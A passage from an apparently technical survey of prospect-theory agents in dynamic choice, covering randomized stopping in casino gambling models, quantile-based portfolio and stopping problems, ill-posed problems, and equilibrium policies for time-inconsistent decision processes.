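With the averaged weighting parameter of 0.65 for both gains and losses, the two weights are equal and the plan has a negative value at every q. The agent then needs 25 rounds even with a coin. Hu and colleagues find that the number rises to 39 if the two separate estimates are swapped, so that the agent distorts the probabilities of losses more.

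A second example involves no extreme probabilities. Tse (2016), in *Dynamic Economic Decision Problems under Behavioural Preferences and Market Imperfections*, considers two rounds of $1 bets and an agent with an exponent of 0.5, a weighting parameter of 0.5 and a loss aversion of 1.15. Without a coin, the best plan to enter has a value of −0.028. With a coin, the agent enters with probability 0.47, bets again with probability 0.45 after a win, and leaves after a loss. This plan has a value of about 0.005, and the smallest probability involved is about 0.05. However, the example requires much weaker loss aversion than the median estimate.

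The agent also has to follow the result of the coin toss. In the single-bet case, if the toss favours betting, the agent must bet with certainty, which it values at −0.60, so it would rather ignore the result. Tse assumes that even a naive agent can commit its current self to the outcome of a toss.

### Leaving on one path and staying on another

In *Path-Dependent and Randomized Strategies in Barberis' Casino Gambling Model*, He, Hu, Obłój and Zhou compare how much Barberis's gambler gains by using the order of past wins and losses to decide when to stop with how much it gains by using a coin toss. Their example has six rounds of $1 bets, a value function exponent of 0.9, a probability weighting parameter of 0.4 and a loss aversion coefficient of 2.25.

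The best plan without memory or coins has a value of 0.250440. A direct calculation gives the same figure for the familiar plan of leaving after a first loss or on returning to zero, and otherwise playing to the end. Under that plan, the agent can be $1 ahead after five rounds in two ways, because its first loss may have come in round three or in round four. It can treat these two cases differently:

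| Choice when $1 ahead after five rounds | Value of the whole plan |
|---|---|
| Always stay | 0.2504 |
| Always leave | 0.2504 |
| Leave on one path, stay on the other | 0.2507 |
| Toss a fair coin | 0.2507 |

The two pure choices are almost equally good, and a half-and-half mixture is better than either. The path-dependent plan's value matches the 0.250693 that Hu reports for the best plan with memory. Hu also gives a randomized plan with a value of 0.250702, found by trial and error.

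These gains are about 0.1%, but the trial-and-error plan was far from the best. Hu and colleagues later found a randomized plan worth 0.257483, which is 2.8% above the original. Almost all of this improvement comes from a biased coin toss before entry that keeps the agent out of the casino with probability 0.201. Adding only this toss to the original plan raises its value to about 0.2573.

### Why a coin can replace memory

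In the table, the path is only a source of randomness. Lepel and Barakat generalize this observation by showing that a randomized policy on the augmented state can match the return distribution of any policy with a longer memory. They prove this by tracking the probabilities forward one date at a time.

Let m(y) be the probability that the agent reaches augmented state y at some date under the original policy. Let π(a | y) be the share of those arrivals on which it chooses action a. The new policy ignores how the agent got to y and chooses a with probability π(a | y). If both policies reach each y with the same probability m(y), then under both the probability of being in y′ at the next date is

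Σ m(y) π(a | y) q(y′ | y, a), where the sum runs over y and a.

The transition probability q does not depend on the path to y, so averaging over paths does not change the distribution of the next state. Since the policies start from the same state, they give the same state distribution at every date, including the last, when the augmented state contains the return. Hu states the same result for stopping problems, in terms of the joint distribution of the stopping date and the final position.

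However, a path-dependent plan cannot always reproduce a randomized one. At any state, it can only stop on some of the paths that lead there and continue on the others. With two equally likely paths, it can leave with probability 0, 1/2 or 1, while the best randomized plan in the six-round example leaves there with probability 0.436. The decision whether to enter cannot depend on the path, because there is no history yet.

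### From five rounds to fifty

Randomizing also makes the casino problem easier to compute. Hu and colleagues search over distributions of the final total instead of over plans, an approach related to the quantile method. Let xₙ be the probability of finishing at least n dollars ahead and yₙ the probability of finishing at least n dollars behind. With $1 bets and T rounds, the objective is

Σ [v(n) − v(n − 1)] w⁺(xₙ) − Σ [v(1 − n) − v(−n)] w⁻(yₙ), with both sums running from n = 1 to T.

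The xₙ and yₙ must decrease as n grows, x₁ + y₁ cannot exceed 1, and the two sets of probabilities must have the same sum because the bets are fair. Further inequalities ensure that the agent can reach the distribution within T rounds. For two rounds, the final total must also lie at most $1 from zero on average, which excludes, for example, an even chance of being $2 ahead or $2 behind.

The program has 2T unknowns, and the number of constraints grows in proportion to T. Hu and colleagues used a general-purpose nonlinear solver on an ordinary desktop, which took 205 seconds for five rounds, 350 seconds for eight, and about seven hours for fifty. An exhaustive search was faster for five rounds but would have taken an estimated 300 days for eight. The solver does not guarantee the best solution here because the objective is neither concave nor convex.

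A second step turns the distribution into a simple stopping rule. Each running total has one cutoff date. The agent continues before that date, leaves after it, and tosses a coin only on the date itself.

In Barberis's main example, the best randomized plan differs from his at two points, both with one round left. With $10 bets, the agent leaves with probability 0.00864 if it is $40 ahead and with probability 0.0368 if it is $20 ahead. The probability of leaving at $40 is so small because the benefit of leaving more often soon disappears. If the agent always bets after four wins, its chances of finishing at least $40 ahead and at least $50 ahead are both 1/32. Leaving occasionally raises the chance of finishing at least $40 ahead and lowers the chance of finishing at least $50 ahead by the same amount. This helps at first because the step from $30 to $40 is worth about 1% more than the step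 from $40 to $50. But as the chance of finishing at least $50 ahead falls, w becomes steeper at that probability, which soon offsets the 1% advantage.

The overall gain here is negligible, but it can be large for other preferences. With two rounds, randomizing with a coin raises the best value by 13% for an agent with an exponent of 0.9, a weighting parameter of 0.5 and a loss aversion of 1.25, and by 94% for an agent with an exponent of 0.5, the same weighting parameter and no loss aversion.

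### Naive agents with a coin

Letting a naive agent decide by coin toss does little to stop it from chasing losses. Hu and colleagues prove that the agent never leaves while it is behind, even with a coin, because with one bet left the value of its plan rises steadily with the probability of betting. The proof covers the Tversky–Kahneman weighting function and others that are at least as steep at 1 − p as at p, for every p up to one half. In the main example, the coin changes the naive agent's actual play only when the agent is back at zero after two rounds, where it leaves with probability 0.179 instead of always staying.

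Hu calculated the plans of an agent with one particular set of preferences in a casino with no closing time. At each total loss from $1 to $5, the agent plans to leave after losing one more dollar, which it expects with 92% to 98% probability. After losing that dollar, it makes the same kind of plan again and so postpones its exit.

Ebert and Strack's never-stopping theorem compares stopping with a plan to continue until wealth reaches one of two thresholds. *Randomized Strategies and Prospect Theory in a Dynamic Context*, by Henderson, Hobson and Tse, shows that an agent who can randomize by tossing a coin may stop voluntarily when wealth is at or above the reference point. Tse's thesis gives the details.

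Randomizing can improve on the two-threshold plan. The earlier bet wins 19 with probability 0.05 and otherwise loses 1. Its value is 0.59 when the value function is linear on each side of the reference point. If the agent plays the bet with probability 0.7 and otherwise stops, the value rises to 0.81. Randomizing reduces the weight on the loss by 34% but the weight on the gain by only 17%, because w⁻ is steep near certainty.

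Some other plan without a coin might still be better than this mixture. Tse therefore finds the best distribution directly for particular preferences and checks whether it includes a chance of ending at current wealth. In one case, v is straight on each side but gains above a ceiling add nothing, as if the casino asked big winners to leave. If the agent loses an amount L with probability p, its average loss is pL, and the loss subtracts

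2.25 × L × w⁻(p) = 2.25 × (average loss) × w⁻(p)/p

from the value of the plan. With the 1992 estimate for losses, the last ratio is lowest when p is about 0.77. The agent therefore spreads its losses over about 77% of cases, but no further. For a ceiling of $100, its best distribution gives it a 2.7% chance of winning $100 and a 77% chance of losing about $3.55. In the remaining cases, about one in five, it ends where it began.

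An agent that can commit has several ways to produce this distribution, all equally good from the start. Tse describes four, but a naive agent replans continually and carries out only the first instant of each plan, so they lead it to behave very differently:

| Way of carrying out the plan | Naive agent at its reference point |
|---|---|
| Leave when wealth falls far enough below its highest level so far | Never leaves |
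| First wait for one of two inner thresholds, then leave at any of the three target levels | Never leaves |
| Toss a coin now and, if it favours playing, leave at the gain or loss target | Leaves at once |
| Leave at a constant rate while at the reference point, or on reaching either target | Leaves after a random amount of time there |

In the third case, the agent tosses the coin again whenever wealth returns to the reference point. Brownian motion returns there infinitely often in any interval, however short, so the agent stops immediately with probability 1. Tse favours the fourth rule because it depends only on current wealth and does not change over time. That requirement is reasonable, but it does not follow from CPT or from naivety. The preferences alone do not determine whether the agent stops at once or never stops.

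Tse also analyses an asset whose price changes by random percentages, with nonnegative drift. For an agent with Tversky and Kahneman's functions, the best distribution gives no probability to stopping at the current price when that price is at or below the reference point, but may give it some when the price is far enough above. A coin toss can therefore lead this naive agent to sell the asset at a gain, but not at a loss.

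### Checking single actions

When an agent's best plan is random, the same action may be consistent with both following the plan and abandoning it. In Barberis's main example, an agent that follows the best randomized plan leaves after four wins with probability 0.00864, while an agent that reconsiders at that point always leaves. An exit there is about 116 times as likely from an agent that has reconsidered, so it is strong evidence that the agent abandoned its plan. In the six-round example, the best plan leaves with probability 0.436 when the agent is $1 ahead with one round left. An agent that reconsiders also always leaves at that point, so an exit is only about 2.3 times as likely after a change of plan and is weak evidence by itself.

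Without a record of the coin tosses, an observer has to rely on frequencies, which can take a long time to collect. In Barberis's example, a faithful agent wins four times in a row on one visit in 16 and then leaves on fewer than one in 100 of those occasions. That exit happens about once in 1,850 visits, so an observer would need thousands of visits to distinguish this agent from one that never leaves after four straight wins.

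Hu shows that every randomized plan in the casino produces the same distribution of outcomes as drawing one deterministic plan at random at the start. If the agent makes and records such a draw, the check becomes much easier, because the observer can predict each later action exactly and treat any difference as a deviation.

The observer also needs the full sequence of wins and losses, which would let them predict every exit by the path-dependent agent in the six-round example. An observer who records only the round and the running total would see the agent leave half the time when it is $1 ahead, as if it had tossed a fair coin.

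## Finding the best precommitted plan by choosing a distribution of outcomes

An agent that can bind itself needs only one plan, the best one as seen from the start. Because the CPT value of a plan depends only on the probability distribution of the final outcome, the agent can find that plan in three steps:

1. Describe all the distributions it can attain.
2. Find the one with the highest CPT value.
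3. Work out a plan that produces it.

The agent never has to value a position it might reach later, so it does not need a Bellman recursion. Hu and colleagues' program for a casino with a fixed number of rounds works this way. In continuous time, the method often gives formulas as well as numerical solutions.

### From probabilities to quantiles

The second step is awkward when the unknowns are probabilities, because they appear inside the curved function w. The usual remedy is to describe the distribution by its quantile function. For p between 0 and 1, the quantile G(p) is the lowest value x such that the outcome is at most x with probability at least p. For example, if a prospect pays 4,000 with probability 0.20 and otherwise nothing, G(p) is 0 for p up to 0.80 and 4,000 for larger p.

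Suppose that all outcomes are gains, and let F(x) be the probability of an outcome of at most x. The outcomes between x and x + dx receive the decision weight

w(1 − F(x)) − w(1 − F(x + dx)) ≈ w′(1 − F(x)) dF(x),

where w′ is the slope of the weighting function. Substituting p for F(x) and G(p) for x, and adding up over all outcomes, gives

V = ∫ v(G(p)) w′(1 − p) dp, with p running from 0 to 1.

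In the example, w′(1 − p) adds up to w(0.20), or 0.260, over the top fifth of the ranks, so V is again 1,040.

The change of variable helps because the weight of a rank is the same for every distribution. The best 1% of outcomes always receives the weight w(0.01), whether those outcomes are worth $10 or $10,000. The unknown G appears only inside v, so the problem looks like expected utility maximization, with ranks in place of states and w′(1 − p) in place of their probabilities. If v is concave, the objective is concave in G and standard optimization methods apply. The change of variable also adds the constraint that G never decreases.

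*A Note on the Quantile Formulation* (2014) uses a further change of variable to remove the weighting function w from the objective. One such change, t = 1 − w(1 − p), turns V into a plain average of v over t and moves w into the constraints.

With losses as well as gains, the value has two parts:

V = ∫ v(G(p)) w⁺′(1 − p) dp + ∫ v(G(p)) w⁻′(p) dp,

where the first integral covers the ranks with gains and the second those with losses. The weight of a rank now depends on whether its outcome is a gain or a loss, which the agent has yet to decide.

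### Buying a distribution in a market

Jin and Zhou (2007), in *Behavioral Portfolio Selection in Continuous Time*, deal with this by solving for gains and losses separately. Their investor trades continuously until a fixed date and measures final wealth X from a reference point. The market is complete, which means that some trading strategy produces any final payoff that is bounded below, if the investor can afford it. A single budget equation therefore describes everything attainable:

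E[ρX] = x₀.

Here x₀ is the investor's initial wealth minus today's cost of the reference wealth. The state price ρ is today's price of a claim that pays $1 only in a given state of the market, divided by the probability of that state. The budget uses unweighted probabilities because the investor is too small to affect market prices.

The cost of a distribution depends on which states deliver the good outcomes. Suppose a boom and a slump are equally likely, and that a claim that pays $1 only in the boom costs 25 cents, while one that pays $1 only in the slump costs 75 cents. An even chance of $100 or nothing then costs $25 if the $100 comes in the boom and $75 if it comes in the slump. Both have the same CPT value, so the investor buys the payoff in the boom. In general, the cheapest way to obtain a distribution is to put its best outcomes in the states with the lowest ρ. The investor can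 therefore choose G first and assign outcomes to states afterwards.

Jin and Zhou fix the set of states in which the investor ends with a gain, and the amount x₊ spent on that gain. The investor then solves two smaller problems by finding the most valuable gain that costs x₊ and the least painful loss whose sale raises x₊ − x₀. Jin and Zhou prove that the gain should occur exactly when ρ is at most some number c, so the last step is a search over only c and x₊.

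The gain problem becomes concave after the change to quantiles. Its solution, under some technical conditions, satisfies

v′(X) w⁺′(F(ρ)) = λρ when ρ ≤ c,

where F is now the distribution function of ρ, and the multiplier λ (not loss aversion here) makes the cost equal x₊. The formula requires ρ / w⁺′(F(ρ)) never to fall as ρ rises. Otherwise it would assign larger gains to more expensive states, and G would be out of order.

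In the loss problem, each further dollar lost hurts less, so the investor accepts the same loss in every state with ρ above c. The best plan is therefore a leveraged gamble on a good market, with a fixed loss in a bad one. To obtain this payoff, the investor must keep to the trading strategy that produces it, even though solving the problem again halfway would generally lead to a different payoff.

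The formulation applies to CPT and to any other objective that depends only on the distribution of final wealth, including expected utility, the trade-off between mean and variance, and the probability of reaching a target.

### Stopping a price

In a stopping problem, the agent can only decide when to sell and cannot buy payoffs state by state. *Optimal stopping under probability distortion* (Xu and Zhou, 2011) studies an agent with no deadline who holds an asset whose price moves up and down by random percentages. Payoffs are never negative, and one weighting function applies to all of them, as in CPT with gains only.

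If the price has no drift, no selling rule can make the average selling price higher than the current price s. Xu and Zhou show that this is the only restriction, so every distribution of positive prices with a mean of at most s results from some selling rule. If the price has a drift, they apply the same argument to a power of the price that has no drift. If the upward drift is strong enough and the payoff always rises with the price, the agent does best never to sell, whatever its weighting function.

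The proof that these distributions are attainable uses Skorokhod embedding, a method of stopping a randomly moving process so that its value on stopping has a given distribution. If the target has only two values, the agent stops at whichever the price reaches first. Other targets may need several stages. For example, if the price starts at 100, the agent can wait until it reaches 80 or 140, stop at 140, and continue from 80 until it reaches 60 or 120. The final price is then 60, 120 or 140 with probabilities 4/9, 2/9 and 3/9, which average 100. Another construction, the Azéma–Yor rule, determines when to stop from only the current price and the highest price so far.

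One of Xu and Zhou's examples shows all three steps. Let v(x) = x^α and w(p) = p^δ, with α < δ < 1, so that the agent overweights good outcomes. It maximizes the quantile integral subject to an average price of s. At each rank, the marginal value v′(G(p)) w′(1 − p) must equal the same constant, which gives

G(p) = ks (1 − p)^(−(1 − δ)/(1 − α)), where k = (δ − α)/(1 − α).

With α = 0.5 and δ = 0.8, k is 0.6. The agent's selling price is never below 0.6s. Its median is 0.79s, and in one case in a hundred it is above 3.8s. The Azéma–Yor rule that produces this distribution is a trailing stop: sell as soon as the price has fallen to 60% of its highest level so far. More overweighting makes the agent wait longer:

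| δ, with α = 0.5 | Sell when the price falls to this share of its high | Plan is as good as selling now for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no weighting) | 100%, so sell at once | 1.00s |
| 0.9 | 80% | 1.01s |
| 0.8 | 60% | 1.07s |
| 0.6 | 20% | 1.80s |
| 0.51 | 2% | 13.0s |
| 0.5 or less | No finite solution | Unlimited |

The plan requires commitment. When the price has fallen to 60% of its high, a naive agent solves the problem again from the current price and finds a new trailing stop better than selling. The new stop is 40% below the current price, so the agent never reaches a point at which it wants to sell. Xu and Zhou remark that the type of plan stays the same over time even though its numbers change, but here that consistency does not make the agent carry out the plan.

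The shape of the weighting function determines which type of plan is best. For a concave v and a price without drift, the results are:

| Weighting function | Effect | Best plan |
|---|---|---|
| Convex | Overweights bad outcomes | Sell at once |
| Concave | Overweights good outcomes | No fixed price triggers a sale |
| Inverted S | Overweights both extremes | Fixed floor, no fixed target |
| S-shaped | Underweights both extremes | Fixed target, no fixed floor |

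Tversky and Kahneman estimated an inverted-S shape for w. In Xu and Zhou's example with this shape, the agent sells at a floor of about 0.72s with probability 0.7. Otherwise, its selling price varies continuously between the floor and about 2.7s. If w is convex or linear, the agent never needs more than two selling prices, whatever the shape of v. The objective is then convex in the distribution function, so its maximum lies at a corner of the attainable set, and the corners are distributions with at most two values.

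### Problems with no best plan

Jin and Zhou call a problem ill-posed if the attainable value has no upper limit. Many CPT problems are ill-posed at ordinary parameter values, and one cause is the overweighting of rare gains. At the median estimates, fair lotteries with an average payoff of $1 become more attractive as they become more extreme:

| Lottery | CPT value | Equally good sure gain |
|---|---|---|
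| $100 with probability 1 in 100 | 3.2 | $3.70 |
| $10,000 with probability 1 in 10,000 | 12.0 | $17 |
| $1 million with probability 1 in 1 million | 41.7 | $69 |

A prize of x dollars with probability 1/x has a value of roughly x^(0.88 − 0.61), which grows without limit as x increases. Jin and Zhou construct a single random payoff with infinite value. It exceeds x with probability 1/(1 + x)², so its mean is 1. With v(x) = √x, its value is 0.79 without probability weighting, but infinite when w⁺(p) = p^(1/4) for probabilities up to one half.

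An investor can also want an unlimited stake when no rare events are involved. In the market with a boom and a slump, suppose an investor whose wealth equals the reference point can gain $3 in the boom for every dollar they agree to lose in the slump. At the median estimates, a $1 stake has a value of 0.085 and a stake of l dollars has a value of 0.085 l^0.88, so a larger stake is always better. At slightly worse prices the value would be negative and the investor would not bet at all. If the exponent for losses were 0.95 instead of 0.88, the best stake would be about $1. This figure depends on the unit of money, because when the exponents differ, λ is the relative weight of a loss and a gain only when both are one unit.

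Debt can also make a problem ill-posed. Jin and Zhou prove that this happens if the value of gains is unbounded, state prices have no upper limit, and the investor does not distort the probabilities of losses. The investor can then finance an enormous gain by promising to pay in very rare states, where a promise raises a lot of money relative to the state's probability. Because the probabilities of losses are unweighted, these promises can reduce the investor's CPT value by an arbitrarily small amount. Weighting those probabilities is therefore necessary for the problem to be well-posed when the value of gains and state prices are unbounded. Weighting the probabilities of gains, however, can make a problem ill-posed.

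A floor on wealth rules out the debt-financed gamble but not the lotteries, because a lottery never loses more than its price. A ceiling on gains would limit the lotteries' appeal, as would a limit on the number of rounds that makes large gains unreachable. A weighting function with a finite slope at zero would also help, because once a prize is rare enough, making it rarer no longer increases its weight relative to its probability.

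Jin and Zhou regard an ill-posed problem as a wrong model because it does not set the trade-off properly. Adding a bound gives the problem a solution, but the bound may then largely determine the plan. Among the three lotteries, the agent picks the one with the largest prize, so knowing the size of that prize helps more in predicting the choice than knowing the agent's exact parameters.

### Leaving a casino that never closes

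He, Hu and colleagues (2019) argue in *Optimal Exit Time from Casino Gambling* that even when a problem is ill-posed, the plans that approach the unattainable value still describe how the agent behaves. Their gambler can take fair $1 bets indefinitely and may toss coins to decide whether to stop. They exclude plans such as waiting for a target with no limit on losses, so every remaining plan has an average total of zero. Conversely, a version of Skorokhod embedding shows that the gambler can attain every distribution over whole dollars with a mean of zero.

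For Tversky and Kahneman's functions, they find three conditions under which no best plan exists:

| Condition | Plans that approach the highest value |
|---|---|
| Exponent for gains above the weighting parameter for gains | Loss-exit: leave at a fixed loss, or at a gain that the gambler sets ever higher |
| Exponent for losses below the weighting parameter for losses | Gain-exit: leave at a modest gain, or at a far larger loss |
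| Exponent for gains above the exponent for losses | No-exit: both exit points move away together |

The lotteries above explain the loss-exit plan, which turns a series of even bets into a small chance of a huge prize. Gain-exit plans arise when the exponent for losses is so low that a huge loss with a tiny probability has almost no effect on the CPT value, even when the average loss is large. A gambler with these preferences might plan to leave after winning $10 or losing $100,000.

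No-exit plans can also arise when the two exponents are equal, if loss aversion is low enough relative to the weighting. The conditions for loss-exit and no-exit plans overlap, and at Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates both kinds of plan have unlimited value. He et al. compare seven experimental studies and find that most estimates imply only the loss-exit plan. But in two of the seven, the exponent for gains is below the weighting parameter, so a best plan may exist.

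To study that case, He and colleagues replace the weighting functions with powers of p, which still overweight rare gains and losses, and then solve for gains and losses separately, as Jin and Zhou do. In one example, the value-function exponents are 0.5 for gains and 0.9 for losses, both weighting parameters are 0.52, and λ is 2.25. The precommitted gambler leaves as soon as they have lost $1, which happens with probability 0.885. They win $1 with probability 0.093 and an average of about $37 in the remaining 2% of cases.

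A naive gambler with the same preferences keeps postponing the exit while behind. When ahead, the gambler may stop, because the best plan from that point gives some probability to finishing with the current total.

Under any of the three conditions in the table, a naive gambler who cannot randomize never leaves the casino. Ebert and Strack's never-stopping theorem relied on arbitrarily small skewed bets, which a casino with fixed $1 stakes does not offer. But if the casino never closes, the gambler can plan for arbitrarily large skewed bets instead.

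### Why a Markov decision process is harder

In a Markov decision process, the CPT value of a return still depends only on its distribution, so the second step still makes sense. The first step, describing the attainable distributions, is harder. Market completeness reduced this task to one budget equation, and embedding reduced it to a condition on the mean, but in a general decision process, rewards and transition probabilities restrict the distribution in many other ways.

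For example, suppose an agent must choose between a sure 3,000 and a 0.8 chance of 4,000. It can attain either distribution, or any mixture of the two by randomizing. It cannot attain a sure 3,200, although this has the same mean as the gamble. It also cannot average the two quantile functions, which would give 1,500 in the worst fifth of cases and 3,500 in the rest, because no action pays those amounts. An investor could achieve this average by putting half its money into each payoff. The agent's set of attainable quantile functions is therefore not convex, and the change of variable loses much of its advantage.

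Even stopping problems can have this difficulty. In the casino with $1 bets, quantile functions take only whole-number values, so He and colleagues optimize over cumulative probabilities instead. Their embedding result also fails if there is a last round. *Optimal stopping under probability distortions and law invariant coherent risk measures* (2015) notes that it is unclear whether Xu and Zhou's analysis extends to problems with a deadline, because embedding does not work for every set of permitted stopping rules.

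For a finite process, the attainable return distributions have an exact description. Let m(y, a) be the probability that the agent reaches augmented state y and takes action a there. These probabilities must be nonnegative, and the probability of leaving each augmented state must equal the probability of arriving in it. A return distribution is attainable if and only if some m that meets these conditions produces it. In the corresponding plan, the agent takes action a in augmented state y with probability proportional to m(y, a).

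However, this description has an unknown for every action in every augmented state, and the number of possible running totals can multiply with each step. A solver may also miss the best plan, as in the casino with a fixed number of rounds. For large problems, researchers usually adjust a policy directly and estimate its CPT value from simulated returns.

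## Equilibrium policies: definition, existence and computation

A sophisticated agent can choose only its next action and must predict those of its later selves, so it cannot choose its whole distribution of outcomes. Since Strotz, economists have modelled this as a game in which the agent at each date is a separate player, and have looked for a policy from which no player wants to deviate if the others follow it.

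In a Markov decision process with a whole-return objective, there is one player for each augmented state y = (n, x, s), made up of the date, the state and the reward so far. Let D(y) be the distribution of the final return when the agent starts at y and follows a policy π. If it takes action a at y and follows π from the next date on, the distribution becomes

D(y, a) = Σ q(x′ | x, a) D(n + 1, x′, s + r(x, a)), where the sum runs over x′.

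With V as the CPT value, π is an equilibrium policy if

V(D(y)) ≥ V(D(y, a)) for every augmented state y and every action a.

*Relaxed Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Markov Decision Processes* (2023) uses the same one-date test for agents whose inconsistency comes from discounting.

Each self checks only whether changing its own action would help. Under expected utility with a finite horizon, this is enough to find the best plan, because if no change at a single date improves a policy, no combination of changes does either. With curved probability weighting, a combination of changes can still help, but no single self can make all of them. The check also applies at states the policy never reaches, because what a later self would do there can affect earlier choices. For example, a gambler may stay out of a casino because of what they would do there after a loss.

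### Working backwards with distributions

With a last date and finitely many actions, the agent can compute an equilibrium policy as follows:

1. At the end, let D(y) assign probability 1 to the total s.
2. One date earlier, form D(y, a) for each augmented state and action by mixing the stored distributions.
3. Compute the CPT value of each D(y, a), keep the action with the highest value, and store its distribution.
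4. Repeat the last two steps back to the start.

Apart from the running total, this is the procedure that Marthe and colleagues showed does not always find the best plan. A sophisticated agent must still use it, because its later self will not carry out the continuations that the procedure discards.

An example of a casino with two $10 even-money bets illustrates the steps. It uses the preferences from Barberis's main example, but with loss aversion lowered from 1.5 to 1.25, which makes two rounds attractive to an agent that can commit.

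| Position | Value of leaving | Value of betting | Distribution stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a win | 8.9 | 6.1 | $10 for certain |
| After a loss | −11.1 | −7.6 | $0 or −$20, equally likely |
| At the door | 0 | −2.6 | $0 for certain |

If the agent enters, its outcome distribution is a mixture of the first two stored distributions, with a 1/2 chance of winning $10 and a 1/4 chance of losing $20. The agent values this at −2.6 and stays out. If it could commit to a plan, it could choose to leave after a loss and bet again after a win, which it values at 0.7.

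A Bellman recursion would pass back the values 8.9 and −7.6 instead of the distributions. Weighting each by w(1/2) = 0.354 would put the value of entering at 0.5, so the agent would enter. This value is wrong because the recursion gives the $20 loss too little weight. Weighting each round separately gives the loss a weight of 0.354 × 0.354 = 0.125, but its overall probability is 1/4, so its weight should be w(1/4) = 0.268.

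How much information the agent must store to work backwards depends on its objective. Nutz and Zhang (2019), in *Conditional Optimal Stopping*, study an agent that averages its payoff only over outcomes in which it survives. In their example, it can stop at date 1 with 10 after an up move or 3 after a down move. If it waits after a down move, it receives 2 or dies, with equal probability. At the start it plans to wait after a down move, because the outcomes in which it dies drop out of the average, which rises from 6.5 to 7.3. After the down move, it prefers to stop and take the 3. Working backwards in this problem requires two numbers per state, the average payoff and the probability of survival, whereas a CPT agent generally needs the whole payoff distribution.

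This still takes little computation in a casino. With fifty rounds, there are 1,275 positions at which the agent can decide, and each stored distribution has at most 51 outcomes, so the mixing takes fewer than 100,000 additions. Hu, Obłój and Zhou needed about seven hours to compute a precommitted plan for the same number of rounds. In other processes, the number of possible running totals can multiply with each step, and the agent then has to round them.

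Rounding is risky when two options are nearly tied, because a tiny error can change which one is chosen. In the earlier example, the agent has a 1/4 chance of reaching a choice between a sure amount and a 0.8 chance of 4,000. If the sure amount is 2,560, the two options are equally good at that node, so either choice gives an equilibrium. But at the start, the equilibrium with the gamble is worth 1,040 and the one with the sure amount is worth 751, so a tiny numerical error could change the value at the start by more than a quarter. Under expected utility, how a later tie is broken never affects the value at the start.

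### Without a final date

If there is no last date, the agent has no starting point for working backwards. Two simple games show what can happen. At each date, the agent can take $100 and leave, or wait. If it waits, it may win a prize, end up with nothing, or face the same choice at the next date. The value function is linear and the weighting parameter is 0.61.

| | Game A | Game B |
|---|---|---|
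| Prize | $250 | $550 |
| Chance of the prize, each time it waits | 5% | 5% |
| Chance of ending with nothing, each time it waits | 5% | 50% |
| Value of waiting if later selves take the $100 | 99.1 | 101.3 |
| Value of waiting if later selves always wait | 105.2 | 97.8 |

Game A has two equilibria. The current self should take the $100 if later selves will take it, and wait if they will wait. Every self prefers the equilibrium in which they all wait. But if the game has a last date, at which the agent must take the money, then by backward induction the agent takes the $100 at once, however distant that date is.

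*Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) describes the same problem for agents that discount inconsistently. Such an agent can have several equilibria that differ in value, and the first self can choose among them because it moves first. The paper says that how the selves might choose is surprisingly understudied, and treats this as a reason to use consistent discounting instead.

In Game B, no constant rule without randomization is an equilibrium, because the current self prefers to wait if later selves take the money and to take it if they wait. Taking the money on every fourth date is an equilibrium, since waiting is worth 101.3, 102.0, 100.7 or 99.4 when the next self to take it comes one, two, three or four dates later. If there is a last date, the agent takes the money on that date and on every fourth date before it. An observer who is wrong about the deadline by one date may therefore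 mispredict what the agent does today, even if the deadline is a thousand dates away.

Nutz and Zhang find the same phenomenon in their survival problem. They prove, under fairly general conditions, that an equilibrium exists when the problem has no last date, by moving the last date further and further into the future. They also construct a problem whose rules never change but whose equilibria all depend on the date.

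### Mixing actions at random

Randomization is the usual remedy when no fixed action is stable. Cao and Wang (2026), in *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization*, report that even a process with finitely many states can lack an equilibrium without randomization. They prove that randomized equilibria exist for a broad class of processes with infinitely many states and possibly unbounded rewards, which may depend on the date and state from which the agent evaluates them. But each self maximizes an expected sum, which is linear in probabilities, so the theorem does not cover probability weighting.

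Linearity matters because it makes a self that is indifferent between two actions equally willing to mix them in any proportion. Suppose that in Game B every later self takes the money with probability 0.08. Waiting is then worth 100, exactly as much as taking the money. For the CPT agent, however, some mixtures are better than either action and some are worse:

| Probability of taking the $100 now | Value |
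|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 |
| 0.1 | 101.6 |
| 0.9 | 96.0 |
| 1 | 100.0 |

The probability of 0.08 is an equilibrium if a self can ignore the result of its own coin toss, because it then compares only the two actions and finds them equally good. A self that can bind itself to the toss prefers a different mixture, and for such selves taking the money with probability 0.17 is an equilibrium, worth 102.1. At that probability, a self that could ignore the toss would always wait, because waiting is worth 101.2 and taking the money only 100.

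For selves that can ignore the coin, an equilibrium exists if there are finitely many augmented states and actions, the weighting and value functions are continuous, and the chance of the process ending at each step is at least some fixed positive number. This follows from Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, because every mixture of the best actions is an acceptable reply, and these mixtures form a convex set. For selves that can bind themselves to a toss, the acceptable replies are the best mixtures. These must form a convex set if the value is quasi-concave, meaning that no mixture is worse than both of the options it combines. The value of 96.0 in the table violates this condition. Game B still has an equilibrium, but the theorem does not guarantee one in general for these selves.

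### A continuum of stopping rules

Huang and colleagues prove a positive result for probability weighting over an infinite horizon. In their procedure, an agent watches a continuously moving price, can stop at any moment, and revises its stopping rule through repeated reasoning until the rule no longer changes.

The procedure converges because the price process is one-dimensional and so crosses its starting point again immediately. If the current rule is to stop at that price, an agent that continues will stop an instant later with the same payoff, so it has no reason to change the rule there. Each round can therefore add stopping prices but never remove any, and the rules approach a limit, which Huang and colleagues prove is an equilibrium. They verify the conditions for this result when the price moves by random percentages and the agent's outcomes are all gains.

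Repeated reasoning does not always converge. In Game B, if all selves revise their choices at once, they alternate forever between taking the money and waiting.

Even when the procedure converges, the result depends on the starting rule. In a variant of the earlier option example, with the same weighting function w(p) = (p² + p)/2, the exercise price is 100 and the asset's price has no drift. The naive agent exercises the option when the price reaches 300. Huang and colleagues show that exercising at any threshold up to 300 is an equilibrium, while higher thresholds are not. If the agent starts from a higher threshold, one round of reasoning lowers it to an equilibrium between 200 and 300. They also calculate how much extra cash would make an inferior equilibrium as good as the best one. At a current price of 150, their formulas give:

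| Rule | Value | Cash needed to match the best equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise at once | 50.0 | 25.0 |
| Exercise at 200 | 65.6 | 14.3 |
| Exercise at 300 | 75.0 | 0 |

An agent that could commit at 150 would wait for 600, a plan worth 78.1.

Selection is easy in this example because no self prefers a lower threshold to 300. Huang and colleagues do not know whether such a best equilibrium exists for other payoffs and weighting functions. In all their examples, the naive rule is either already an equilibrium or is never to stop, in which case it leads to immediate stopping. Whether this holds generally is also open. *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (2015) gives a case with discounting in which the best equilibrium differs from the one the naive rule leads to.

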